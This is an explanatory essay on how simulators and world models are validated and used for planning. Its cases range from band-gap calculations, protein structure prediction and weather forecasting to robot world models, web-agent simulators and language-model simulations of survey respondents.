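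The agent could then lower the removal rate until the simulator also gives 62, but this match would prove little, since adjusting one number can fit one measurement whatever the cause. A better test uses measurements that were not used in the adjustment. The philosopher Wendy Parker similarly argues that a match is good evidence only if the simulator would probably have failed to match had it been wrong. She thinks too many evaluations just put simulated and observed results side by side.

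Researchers often turn to simulation because data are sparse or an experiment would be impractical or unethical, so simulators are often most needed for the systems where they are hardest to validate.

### Computing a band gap

Physicists thoroughly understand the laws that govern ordinary materials, but they still can't accurately calculate some of these materials' basic properties. One is the *band gap*, a range of energies that electrons in a solid can't have. Its size determines the colour of an LED's light and which wavelengths a solar cell can absorb.

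In principle, the band gap can be calculated from the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. But electrons repel one another, so the calculation has to describe them jointly. Suppose a computer divides space into a grid with 10 points in each direction, or 1,000 points in total. Describing one electron then takes 1,000 numbers. Describing two takes 1,000², or a million, because there is a number for every combination of positions. The repeating unit of table salt, one sodium and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons, so describing it takes 1,000²⁸ = 10⁸⁴ numbers. Electrons are interchangeable, which reduces the count, but more than 10⁵⁰ numbers remain, far too many for any computer to store.

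*Density functional theory* avoids this explosion by working with the electron density, which is the concentration of electrons at each point. On the same grid, salt's electron density takes only 1,000 numbers to describe. But physicists have to approximate the term for how the electrons affect one another. The simplest common version, the local density approximation, treats the electrons around each point as if they belonged to a uniform gas.

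*Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) reports that this approximation underestimates band gaps by about 50%. This error is a bias, so a finer grid or a longer run won't remove it.

Großmann and colleagues compared band gaps calculated with better methods to measurements of real materials. Two of the best versions of density functional theory, mBJ and HSE06, had average errors of 0.58 and 0.82 electronvolts on the 94 materials for which every method produced an answer. The most accurate method, from a family called *GW*, starts from density functional theory and adds a much more detailed treatment of how the electrons interact. Its average error was 0.30 electronvolts. A green LED has a band gap of about 2.3 electronvolts, so with an error of that size, the predicted color could be orange or blue.

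Accuracy also depends on the type of material. Mohn, Fjellvåg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Density Functional Theory for Accurate Calculation of Nitride Band Gaps*, tested 36 nitrogen compounds and found that mBJ and HSE06 were off by 11–12% on average, compared with about 30% in the broader set of 472 materials that Großmann and colleagues used.

The time needed for a standard *GW* calculation grows with the fourth power of the number of atoms in the repeating unit, so doubling the atoms makes it take 16 times as long. If a crystal with 6 atoms took an hour, one with 60 would take over a year and one with 600 more than 11,000 years. Großmann and colleagues had hoped to test all 472 materials but had to limit the most demanding methods to crystals with at most six atoms per unit. That left 171, and the most accurate method produced converged answers for 101. The project used several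 million hours of processor time.

Predicting every band gap to within 1% would require an error of about 0.02 electronvolts or less for the green LED. No current method is close to that accurate. Großmann and colleagues solved the equations of their best method only to within 0.1 electronvolts, so it would fail verification against this target even if the equations were right.

A simulation can match a measurement because its errors cancel. For diamond, the best method gives a band gap of 5.64 electronvolts, close to the measured 5.5. The calculation leaves out the vibrations of the atoms, which lower the gap by about 0.4 electronvolts, but another error nearly cancels this omission. An agent that saw only the match would trust the method too much on materials where the errors don't cancel.

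Simulation can also expose a bad measurement. For beryllium selenide, the reported band gap was 5.5 electronvolts and the calculated one was 3.98. Großmann and colleagues concluded that the original experimenters had measured a different, larger gap in the same material, and a later experiment had found 3.8 ± 0.2. They could reasonably question the measurement because the method had matched so many other measurements. They mostly investigated cases of disagreement, though, so they could easily have missed a wrong measurement that agreed with the calculation.

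The simulated crystal may also differ from the one in the laboratory. Calculations usually assume a perfect crystal, in which copper sulphide has no band gap. Measurements give a gap of 1.1–1.2 electronvolts, probably in part because real samples have displaced and missing atoms.

These calculations are still useful for screening. If a company has 1,000 candidate materials, a rough calculation can eliminate most of them, and chemists can make and measure the rest.

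### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain usually folds into a particular shape, which helps determine what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years, so biologists have long tried to calculate it from the protein's amino acid sequence.

Researchers who predict protein structures have tested their methods every two years since 1994 in a contest called CASP. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have worked out but not published, or are about to work out. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results. Because the answers are unpublished, a team can't tune its program to them, and a learned model can't have memorised them.

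The main score averages the percentages of amino acids that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom. If the percentages are 60%, 80%, 95% and 100%, the score is 83.75. The organisers informally consider a score of about 90 comparable to experimental results. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4.

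AlphaFold 2 is a learned simulator that predicts a protein's final shape without following the chain as it folds. Its developers trained it on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had deposited in a public database over several decades. It also compares a protein with related ones from other species, and it is much less accurate when it finds few of them. CASP later added RNA, which has far fewer known structures, and predictions for RNA have been clearly worse. This is good evidence that the success with proteins depended on abundant data as well as the program's design.

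Success at CASP shows that a program can predict protein structures. A drug company also needs to know whether blocking a protein will help a patient, and CASP doesn't test that.

### Weather forecasts

Traditional weather models are mechanistic. They divide the atmosphere into boxes and apply the laws of motion and heat, with simplified rules for clouds and other small processes. Several times a day, forecasters compare a short forecast with new readings from satellites, balloons and ground stations, correct the model's estimate of the current weather, and run it again. This real-world feedback keeps the simulation from drifting far from the actual weather.

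Forecasters can score each forecast as soon as the day arrives. One common score compares it with simply predicting the average for the time of year:

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecast ÷ mean squared error of the seasonal average)

If forecasts of tomorrow's temperature are typically off by 2 degrees and the seasonal average is off by 4, the forecasts' skill is 1 − 2²/4², or 75%. Forecasts for three weeks ahead have zero skill if they are also off by 4 degrees. These scores show how far ahead a forecast is worth using, a range that has grown by about a day per decade.

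Daily scores also made it easy to compare learned models with mechanistic ones. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which learned from 39 years of weather data, beat the leading European physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. But GraphCast still depended on a physics-based model, which had produced its training data by filling the gaps between observations.

### What the two successes share

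Both fields had abundant past measurements, a system that kept following the same rules, and scores that arrived soon enough to correct mistakes. Band gaps and the lake meet these conditions less well:

| What someone wants to predict | Past measurements | Stability of the system | Time until a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A protein's shape | About 170,000 structures by 2020 | Same chemistry in every cell | Months |
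| Tomorrow's weather | Millions of readings a day | Same physics, slowly changing climate | One day |
| A new material's band gap | Hundreds of well-studied materials | Same physics, but samples differ | As long as it takes to make a sample |
| The lake after a dose | A dozen other lakes | The dose may change how the lake works | Several summers |

A simulator can be accurate without all three. In 2015, a NASA spacecraft flew past Pluto, which no spacecraft had visited before. But the law of gravity had already passed centuries of tests on planets, and controllers corrected the course along the way.

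Daily weather scores also test only predictions from observation, which Pearl calls "seeing", while the lake agent has to predict the effect of an intervention, which he calls "doing". If an agent plans many steps ahead, its errors can grow from one step to the next, and if its plan depends on what people do, it has to simulate them too.

### The A-Lab's disputed materials

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that tries to make materials that exist only as predictions. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. The lab chose compounds that were stable or nearly stable according to density functional theory. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from their X-ray patterns, which depend on how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. The team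 originally reported making 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days, and the paper's first title was *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that none of the materials was new. They counted 36 compounds as claimed full successes and found errors in the analysis of 35 of them. In 18 cases the proposed structure fitted the X-ray pattern very poorly, and in 24 there was no evidence that the atoms had the predicted order.

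One example is a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate, fixed places, which would add a peak to the X-ray pattern at about 21 degrees. The sample had no such peak. Leeman and colleagues think it was a mixture chemists have studied for years, in which the two metals share the same places at random. Such disorder is common in real crystals but was not included in the database of predictions because it is hard to compute. They estimate that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

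Gerbrand Ceder, one of the team's leaders, replied in December 2023 with further data. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he agreed a person could analyse the samples better but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Szymanski and colleagues conceded more in a formal correction, *Author Correction* (2026), explaining that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". After reanalysing the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and classed four as inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake, so the corrected result is 36 of 57, or 63%.

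The correction largely settles novelty, but not what counts as a success. The A-Lab team accepts a partly disordered version of the target, while the critics want evidence of the predicted order. The critics' standard is better for judging the simulator because the calculation was about a specific ordered crystal, though a chemist who just wants a useful powder might not care about the order.

Stability is also only a proxy for whether the laboratory could make the compound. Eleven of the 17 failures involved reactions that were too slow, and a compound's stability doesn't determine how fast it forms. Szymanski and colleagues attributed three other failures to errors or limits in the calculations. Among the 57 targets, they found no clear relationship between calculated stability and success, possibly because they had chosen only compounds with good calculated stability. Without a comparison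 group of compounds that the calculations rejected, the 63% doesn't show how much the simulation helped.

The X-ray test wasn't fully independent of the simulation, either. The A-Lab's software looked for patterns that the team had simulated from the same database of ordered crystals, so the prediction and its test both relied on the assumption that the atoms were ordered. Leeman and colleagues found the problem by comparing the samples with disordered compounds that chemists had already catalogued.

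## Planning inside a simulator and the gap to reality

The A-Lab's team used calculations to choose which materials to make. An agent with a simulator can also try out whole sequences of actions before it takes the first one.

### The planning loop

A common method, which engineers call model predictive control, repeats six steps:

1. Propose many possible sequences of actions.
2. Simulate each sequence several steps ahead.
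3. Score the predicted outcomes.
4. Take the first action of the best sequence in the real system.
5. Observe what happens.
6. Plan again from there.

Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Distillation*, control real robots this way, using a learned simulator called a world model. Their robot arm plans five actions ahead at five actions per second, so it simulates only one second of the future. Their four-legged robot simulates half a second. That is too short to show whether a peg will end up in its hole, so another learned model estimates how promising the last simulated state is. The score of a sequence of *T* actions is then:

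score = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹*r*ₜ₋₁ + γᵀ*v*

Here each *r* is a predicted reward, *v* is the estimate for everything after the last simulated step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. (Their planner blends the sampled sequences, giving more weight to those with higher scores, instead of simply taking the best one.)

Steps 5 and 6 use real feedback, which can make up for a poor simulator. Suppose the lake has 100 micrograms of phosphorus per litre and the town wants 20. The simulator predicts that each monthly dose will remove 20, so the agent plans four doses, but each dose actually removes only 10. If the contractor applies all four without measuring, the lake ends up at 60. If the agent measures the lake after every dose and plans again, it finds 90 after the first dose instead of the predicted 80 and keeps going. It reaches 20 after eight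 doses, even though nobody corrected the simulator.

This only works if the early mistakes do little harm, because measuring the lake after the first dose can't reverse the damage if that dose kills the fish.

Most web agents also rely on real feedback. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) distinguishes agents that choose one action at a time from agents that write a complete plan and then follow it. The researchers knew of no established web agent that strictly did the latter, so they built one. The agent in *Plan-MCTS* (2026) searches among plans, but it tests parts of them by carrying them out on the website, because random simulation is impractical for web pages. This is fine on a test site that can be reset, but an agent can't place a real order just to test a plan. A web agent's success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do without trial and error.

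### Four sources of the gap

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, use a definition from robotics:

*G*(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

Here π is the agent's *policy*, the rule it uses to choose actions, and ψ is its score on some measure, in the simulator (*s*) or in reality (*r*). If an agent completes 90% of its tasks on a copy of a website and 60% on the real site, the gap is 30 points.

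They trace the gap to differences in what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the system responds (the *transition*), and what counts as success (the *reward*). Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, estimated the size of each. They took 199 tasks in which a model has to call the right tool and disturbed them in 22 ways, based on bug reports from real software and on published studies. Then they tested 21 models. In the table, the examples imagine a web agent that has practised on a copy of a chemical supplier's site and now has to order from the real one:

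| Source of the gap | Example for the web agent | Typical loss of accuracy in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A pop-up covers the price | Under 5 points |
| Action | The real page has two buttons labelled "Order" | 10–20 points |
| Transition | The site times out after the agent clicks | About 30 points |
| Reward | The copy counts any completed order as a success, but the town also cares about the delivery fee | About 40 points |

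The tests for reward used misleading names and descriptions. Models often chose a tool whose name suggested it was fast or cheap, even though its description listed a higher cost.

The numbers depend on how the researchers disturbed the tasks. In the transition tests, a model's first tool call always failed, so the 30 points are the average loss when a call fails. If only 2% of real calls failed, the average loss would be about 0.6 points. Similarly, the small loss for observation comes from typing errors and rephrased text. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which users switched from English to Chinese, and error rates rose from 13.5% to 28.5% for GPT-5 and from 5.5% to 46.5% for Qwen3-Next-80B. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in Chinese values where the tool accepted only English ones.

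Larger models were not consistently more robust. One model family lost 43 points in the reward tests at 8 billion parameters and 51 at 32 billion. But Zhou and colleagues tested mostly small open models, and current leading models may be more robust.

### How small errors add up

The *simulation lemma*, a result in reinforcement learning, bounds a simulator's error over a whole plan when its error at each step is small.

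Let each step bring a reward between 0 and 1, and let a reward *t* steps away count γᵗ as much as one now. A plan is then worth at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. Let ε be the simulator's largest one-step error in *total variation*, meaning the largest difference between the probability it gives to any event and the true probability. For example, if a pump has a 0.1% chance of failing tomorrow and the simulator gives it no chance, ε is 0.001.

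Now let Δ be the largest difference, from any starting point, between what a policy is worth in the simulator and what it is worth in reality. Today's reward is the same in both. From tomorrow on, there are two possible errors. The simulator may put up to ε of the probability on the wrong state, and since a state is worth between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), this changes the value by at most ε/(1 − γ). The simulator may also misjudge what happens after tomorrow, by at most Δ. Both errors lie one step away, so they count γ as much:

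Δ ≤ γ(ε/(1 − γ) + Δ)

Collecting the Δ terms gives:

Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a per-step simulator error of ε = 0.001, a value computed in the simulator can be wrong by up to 9.9 out of 100. With ε = 0.01 the limit is 99, which is almost useless because no value can be wrong by more than 100.

This is a worst case. How bad things actually get depends on whether the system recovers from the event that the simulator missed. Suppose the lake plan needs a pump to run every day, each day of running is worth 1, and the simulator assumes that the pump never fails. In reality it fails with probability ε each day:

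| ε | Limit from the lemma | Actual error if a failure is permanent | Actual error if a failure lasts one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | 1.0 |

At ε = 0.001, the same error in predicting the next day matters about 90 times as much when a failure is permanent as when it can be repaired. Replanning helps only with repairable failures, where the agent can, for example, see that a pump has stopped and send a mechanic.

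It is also hard to find out whether ε is small enough. The town would have to watch the pump for about 3,000 days, or just over eight years, to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand failure.

### Why planning finds the simulator's errors

The lemma concerns a single policy chosen in advance. A planning agent compares many candidates and picks the highest-scoring one, which widens the gap between simulation and reality.

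Suppose 100 plans for the lake are all equally good. The simulator's score for each plan has a random error that follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The agent picks the plan with the highest score, which is the one with the highest error. On average, the agent will expect about 25 points more from that plan than it gets. With 10,000 plans, the gap grows to about 39 points. Decision analysts call this overestimate the *optimizer's curse*, and it occurs even though the simulator's score for each plan is unbiased.

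Searching can still be worthwhile, because plans usually do differ in true value. If their true values also have a standard deviation of 10, the best-looking of 100 plans will score about 35 points above average but actually be about 18 points better. With 10,000 plans, the winner will score about 54 points above average and be about 27 points better. The agent benefits from the larger search even though half of the apparent gain comes from simulator error. It can correct its estimate by halving the apparent gain, or by scoring the winner again with a simulator whose errors are independent of the first one's.

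Larger searches become harmful when a few plans trigger large errors in the simulator. Suppose one plan in 1,000 triggers a bug, such as a dose so big that the computed phosphorus level drops below zero and earns an impossibly good score. An agent that tries 100 plans has about a 10% chance of including such a plan. An agent that tries 10,000 will almost certainly include one, and will choose it because of its score.

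Levy and colleagues expect planners to "exploit model errors" wherever the training data are thin. In simulation, they trained a world model only on skilled demonstrations of inserting a peg into a hole, and a robot that used it to plan succeeded 10% of the time. When the same amount of training data also included mistakes, recoveries and failed attempts, the robot succeeded 90% of the time. Planners try many bad actions, and a model trained only on expert demonstrations has no examples from which to learn their results.

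### Varying the simulator

One remedy is *domain randomization*, which trains an agent in many randomly varied versions of the simulator. If friction, lighting and camera angle change between practice runs, the agent has to learn behaviour that works across the whole range of conditions, which may include those of the real world.

Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors*, trained a world-action model to control a robot arm, using about 800 simulated demonstrations for each of four tasks, such as lifting a banana or opening a drawer. They varied the textures, lights, camera positions and placement of objects. The model succeeded in 14 of 40 trials (35%) on a real arm, without training on any real demonstrations. Another kind of model succeeded in 25% of trials when trained on 50 real demonstrations per task, and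 in 5% when trained on 10.

This shows that simulation can replace some real practice, but not how much randomization contributed, since the team didn't test their model without it. The comparison also mixes two different kinds of model. With 40 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 22% to 50%, and even 50% would be too low for a task that has to work the first time.

Randomization also helps software agents. Zhou and colleagues retrained a small model on disturbed versions of its training tasks. Its loss shrank from 45 points to 33 in the reward tests. It also shrank from about 32 points to 23 in the transition tests, even though the training never included a tool that failed while running. They think the model learned to be more persistent. It made no tool calls in 47% of its transition-test failures before the retraining and in 34% afterwards.

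That result matters because randomization normally covers only the factors someone thought to vary. A general habit, such as trying again after a failure, can help with problems nobody anticipated, but only when the agent gets a second attempt.

### Adjusting the simulator with a little real data

Levy and colleagues use a small amount of real experience to correct for the simulator's errors. They first train a world model on a very large number of simulated attempts (100 million for the four-legged robot). The model has separate parts for interpreting sensor readings, predicting what an action will do, and estimating how good the result is. When the robot starts moving in the real world, they retrain only the part that predicts what actions do.

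A peg closer to its hole is better than one further away, both in the simulator and in reality. The component that judges states only has to rank them correctly, and small inaccuracies tend not to change the ranking. Physical details, such as how much a foot slips, do differ between the simulator and reality.

In one task, the four-legged robot had to walk up two Teflon-covered panels. Before the adjustment, the model predicted that the robot's foot would hold firm. Afterwards it predicted the slip, and its average prediction error on a walk it hadn't trained on fell from 0.076 to 0.019. The planner then chose movements that allowed for slipping. Across four real tasks, 15–30 minutes of real data were enough for substantial improvement, and the method typically scored about twice as high as any alternative.

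The short time is possible only because of the simulation before it. In simulated tests of the peg task, success fell from 90% to 72% with half the simulated data and to 6% with a tenth of it. Simulation can greatly reduce the real feedback an agent needs, but the robot still had to slip on the actual Teflon, which it could do many times without much harm. For the lake, the equivalent would be dosing a walled-off bay. Levy and colleagues also warn that progress can stall if the judging part, which they leave unchanged, no longer scores better real attempts above good ones.

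### Penalising uncertain predictions

An agent can also avoid plans that its simulator knows little about. A common way to do this is to train several simulators on the same data with different random starting points, and to lower a plan's score when they disagree:

adjusted score = average prediction − λ × standard deviation of the predictions

λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose five simulators score plan A at 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62, and plan B at 20, 30, 85, 90 and 95. Plan B has the higher average, 64 to plan A's 60, but its standard deviation is 36, while plan A's is 1.6. With λ = 1, the adjusted scores are 58 for A and 28 for B, so the agent chooses A.

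*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 163 works, lists one such method, MOPO, among the defences against errors in a model's predictions. The method counters the optimizer's curse because a plan that has a high average only because one simulator erred in its favour will also have a large spread. But it can't detect an error that all the simulators share, such as leaving out the carp.

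### Web agents that predict the next page

A language model can simulate a website. *DynaWeb* (2026) gives the instructions for one such simulator. The model receives the user's goal, the current page and an action, such as clicking a button. It reasons about what will change, then writes the next page as an accessibility tree, a structured outline that screen readers use.

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) tests whether such predictions help an agent choose. The agent was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, working on WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on copies of websites:

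| How the agent chose each action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Took the first action it thought of | 13.9% |
| Proposed five actions and picked one | 21.8% |
| Proposed five, saw a prediction of what each would do, and picked one | 28.5% |

More than half of the improvement came from considering five options, which requires no simulator. The predictions added 6.7 points. That is 11 of the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, and some of the difference could be due to chance.

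A separate test provides better evidence that the predictions are informative. A ranking model picked the preferred action over four others 55.8% of the time without the predictions and 72.7% of the time with them.

The researchers had trained their simulator to bring out the differences between actions. To test it, they gave another model a prediction and two real pages, one of which was the page that the action really led to. That model identified the right page 80.8% of the time with their simulator's predictions and 49.4% of the time with GPT-4o's, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent that asks itself what will happen next may therefore learn nothing, at least with a model of that age. Poor predictions can also reduce accuracy. On one set of office tasks, adding an older simulator's predictions lowered a ranking model's accuracy in choosing between two actions from 77.6% to 69.1%.

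The agent simulated only one step before each action and then saw the real page, so the improvement from 21.8% to 28.5% comes from simulation combined with real feedback. The improvement would probably be smaller if the agent carried out a whole plan without seeing the real pages along the way, because errors would build up.

### Scoring robots in generated video

Developers also use world models to test robots. Given an image of the scene and the robot's actions, a video model generates a video of what would happen, and another model judges whether the robot succeeded. This saves a lot of work, because someone testing a real robot has to put the objects back after every attempt.

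Researchers usually report the correlation between simulated and real success rates across several policies. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses it as its main measure. A correlation of 1 means that the simulated and real rates, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports 0.989, *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies with 90 sessions each, and *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.877.

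These numbers are impressive, but the correlation can be high even when the errors are large. If three policies succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in reality and 50%, 70% and 90% of the time in the simulator, the correlation is 1. A developer could safely use the simulator to pick the best policy, but not to decide whether that policy is good enough to use.

Errors of this kind do occur. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both of the video models tested made tasks look easier than they were. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes one cause: after a robot fails to grasp an object, the video may show it completing the task anyway. For an earlier model, the line that best fits the results is:

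predicted success = 0.919 × actual success + 0.087

A policy that actually succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. More training reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, though the "actual" results came from a physics simulation rather than real robots.

The way a study supplies the robot's actions also matters. In Jeon and Ye's tests, the policy reacts to the generated video, as it would have to if the simulator replaced the real world. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the video model is given each session's actions. If these came from the real sessions, as the description suggests, the robot had already adjusted them in response to its camera images, so the simulator benefited from some real feedback.

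Simulators can also rank policies in the wrong order. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested several video models that generate each picture through repeated refinement. With refinement cut to two steps to save computation, some of the models ranked a policy called Octo above one called OpenVLA, although OpenVLA does better on real robots. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator can misrank a controller that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the model. This is the optimizer's curse again. The correlations above come from policies that nobody had selected for doing well in the simulator. If a developer generated 10,000 policies and kept the one with the highest simulated score, a correlation of 0.98 across six ordinary policies would be little evidence of how well the winner performs in reality.

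### Waymo's simulated miles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has used simulation on a much larger scale. In 2021 the company said its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, or 1,000 simulated miles for every real one.

Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* argues that Waymo's 20 million real miles made its 20 billion simulated miles useful, because engineers could compare the simulator with real driving and correct the differences. The article contrasts this with a government planning an invasion, which can't carry out practice invasions to collect data for a simulator.

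The article also argues that engineers can't simulate a problem they don't know about. For example, fuel sloshing in a tank can push a rocket off course, but a simulator will show this only if its designers included the sloshing, in which case they could have designed the rocket to avoid it. This is slightly overstated, because a program that computes the fuel's motion from the laws of fluids can reveal sloshing that no engineer had considered. But somebody first has to decide to treat the fuel as a moving liquid and not as a fixed weight, and without failed launches to learn from, it is hard to know which simplifications are safe.

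The article is a few years old, so its list of things Waymo's cars couldn't do, such as carry passengers on freeways, is a poor guide to what they can do now. But its explanation of the remaining difficulties is still useful. The cars had trouble in situations that are hard to simulate. To simulate a police officer directing traffic, for example, the simulator has to predict what the officer will decide to do as well as how the officer's arms move.

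## Simulating people and their reactions

Larger plans can depend on how thousands of people respond, whereas a driverless car has to predict one police officer at a time. The lake town can bind the phosphorus already in its water, but the algae will return unless residents stop fertilising their lawns. The town could send everyone a letter asking them to stop, and it would help to predict how much less fertiliser they would use. Nobody has equations for this, so researchers have started using language models to simulate people's responses.

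The easiest way to simulate someone's reaction to the letter is to give the model a demographic profile, such as a retired teacher of 68 who votes Republican, and ask how that person would respond. Many such profiles make a simulated survey sample. To estimate the letter's effect, an agent simulates the sample with and without the letter and takes the difference between the average responses. Another way, which takes more work, is to give the model a real person's interview or survey answers so that it imitates that individual. Researchers often call the result a *digital twin*.

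Simulated people can also interact, which matters if neighbours influence one another. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a virtual town of 25 characters who held conversations, spread news and organised activities. Later simulations have up to a million agents, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). But in the original evaluation, 100 people compared the characters' interview answers for believability, which doesn't show that real people would behave the same way. Agents that run on the same model also share its biases, however many there are.

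### Predicting survey experiments

The best early evidence came from Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects. GPT-4 simulated the participants from demographic profiles. Its predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, at least matching the accuracy of human forecasters.

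In the version published in *Nature*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) report that the correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when the model's training data ended, which suggests that GPT-4 had not simply read the results during training. On 15 megastudies (large experiments that compare many interventions at once), GPT-4's correlations were lower but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

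Lehr (2024) found that ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success with highly novel data. This is compatible with success at predicting unpublished survey experiments, because an unpublished experiment may still resemble hundreds of published ones.

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with three models. The models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects but only 46–63% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. For the town, an interaction might be that the letter works on people who swim in the lake but annoys everyone else.

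### A high correlation with overstated effects

The economist Bickley notes that GPT-4's predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones. As in the tests of robots in generated video, the correlation can be high all the same. Suppose the town has drafted five letters, and the effect is the rise in the percentage of residents who stop fertilising:

| Letter | Real effect | Predicted effect | Error if the town predicts no effect | Error of the simulation |
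|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The correlation is 1, yet the simulation's errors are the same size as those from predicting that no letter will have any effect. The town could use the simulation to pick the best letter, but not to decide whether to send one. Suppose each percentage point is worth $1,000 to the town, and printing and postage cost $7,000. The simulation predicts a profit of $3,000 from letter E, but the town would lose $2,000.

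Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from the same archive. The predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the measured effects, but their mean squared error was only 10% lower than that of predicting no effect every time. Rescaling each study's predictions by a factor estimated from the other studies increased the reduction to 66%. So a set of real experiments can correct much of the exaggeration in the predictions, even if none of them tested the letter in question.

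The correction may not carry over to another model or outcome. Shao and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much newer model, simulate people in two experiments that told participants how common a certain view on climate change was. On an index of beliefs about what others think, real participants moved by 0.351 standard deviations and simulated ones by only 0.065, so halving the prediction would have made it less accurate.

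*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that rankings from simulations are coarser than they look, and that researchers can find out how much coarser only by comparing them with human data. If the simulation ranks letter E just ahead of letter D, the town shouldn't give the difference much weight.

### Imitating particular people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate individuals. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. According to *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues,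 2025), the original headline result was that the simulations were 85% as accurate as participants' own repeated answers.

In 2026 Park's team revised the study with Claude Opus 5.5 and more comparisons:

| Basis for the prediction | Share of survey answers it got right |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
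| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic profiles were hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer, but interviews were clearly better. On the same measure as the 85%, the most common answer would score 75% (59.3 ÷ 79.5).

Peng's team got less encouraging results. They used GPT-4.1 to build digital twins of people from their answers to 500 questions, then ran 19 preregistered studies on both the people and their twins. Many of the studies were new, so they couldn't have been in the model's training data. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people's responses and their twins' was only about 0.2.

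The twins scored 75% on accuracy, which measures how close an answer is on the scale. Random answers scored 63%. Twins built from demographics alone did about as well as those given all 500 answers. These answers mainly helped the model tell people apart. On one outcome, they raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose only from 89% to 91%.

They didn't improve predictions of the average answer, which were off by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that surveying about ten real people would be roughly as accurate.

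It isn't clear why personal information helped so much more in the revised study by Park and colleagues. Their model was newer, and their questions were closer to the information the model was given. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. An interview about someone's life is probably less informative about how they will react to a letter they have never seen.

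### Why the direction is easier than the rest

Canceling errors can explain how these results fit together. If every simulated resident is 15 points too willing to help the lake, with or without the letter, the error disappears when the agent subtracts the average without the letter from the average with it. Averaging over many residents also partly cancels mistakes about individuals. To get the direction of the effect right, the model only has to predict whether such a letter tends to make people more or less willing to help.

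To predict the size of a reaction, a model has to estimate accurately how strongly people respond, and nothing cancels an exaggerated response. The model can't rely on averaging at all when it predicts one resident's answer.

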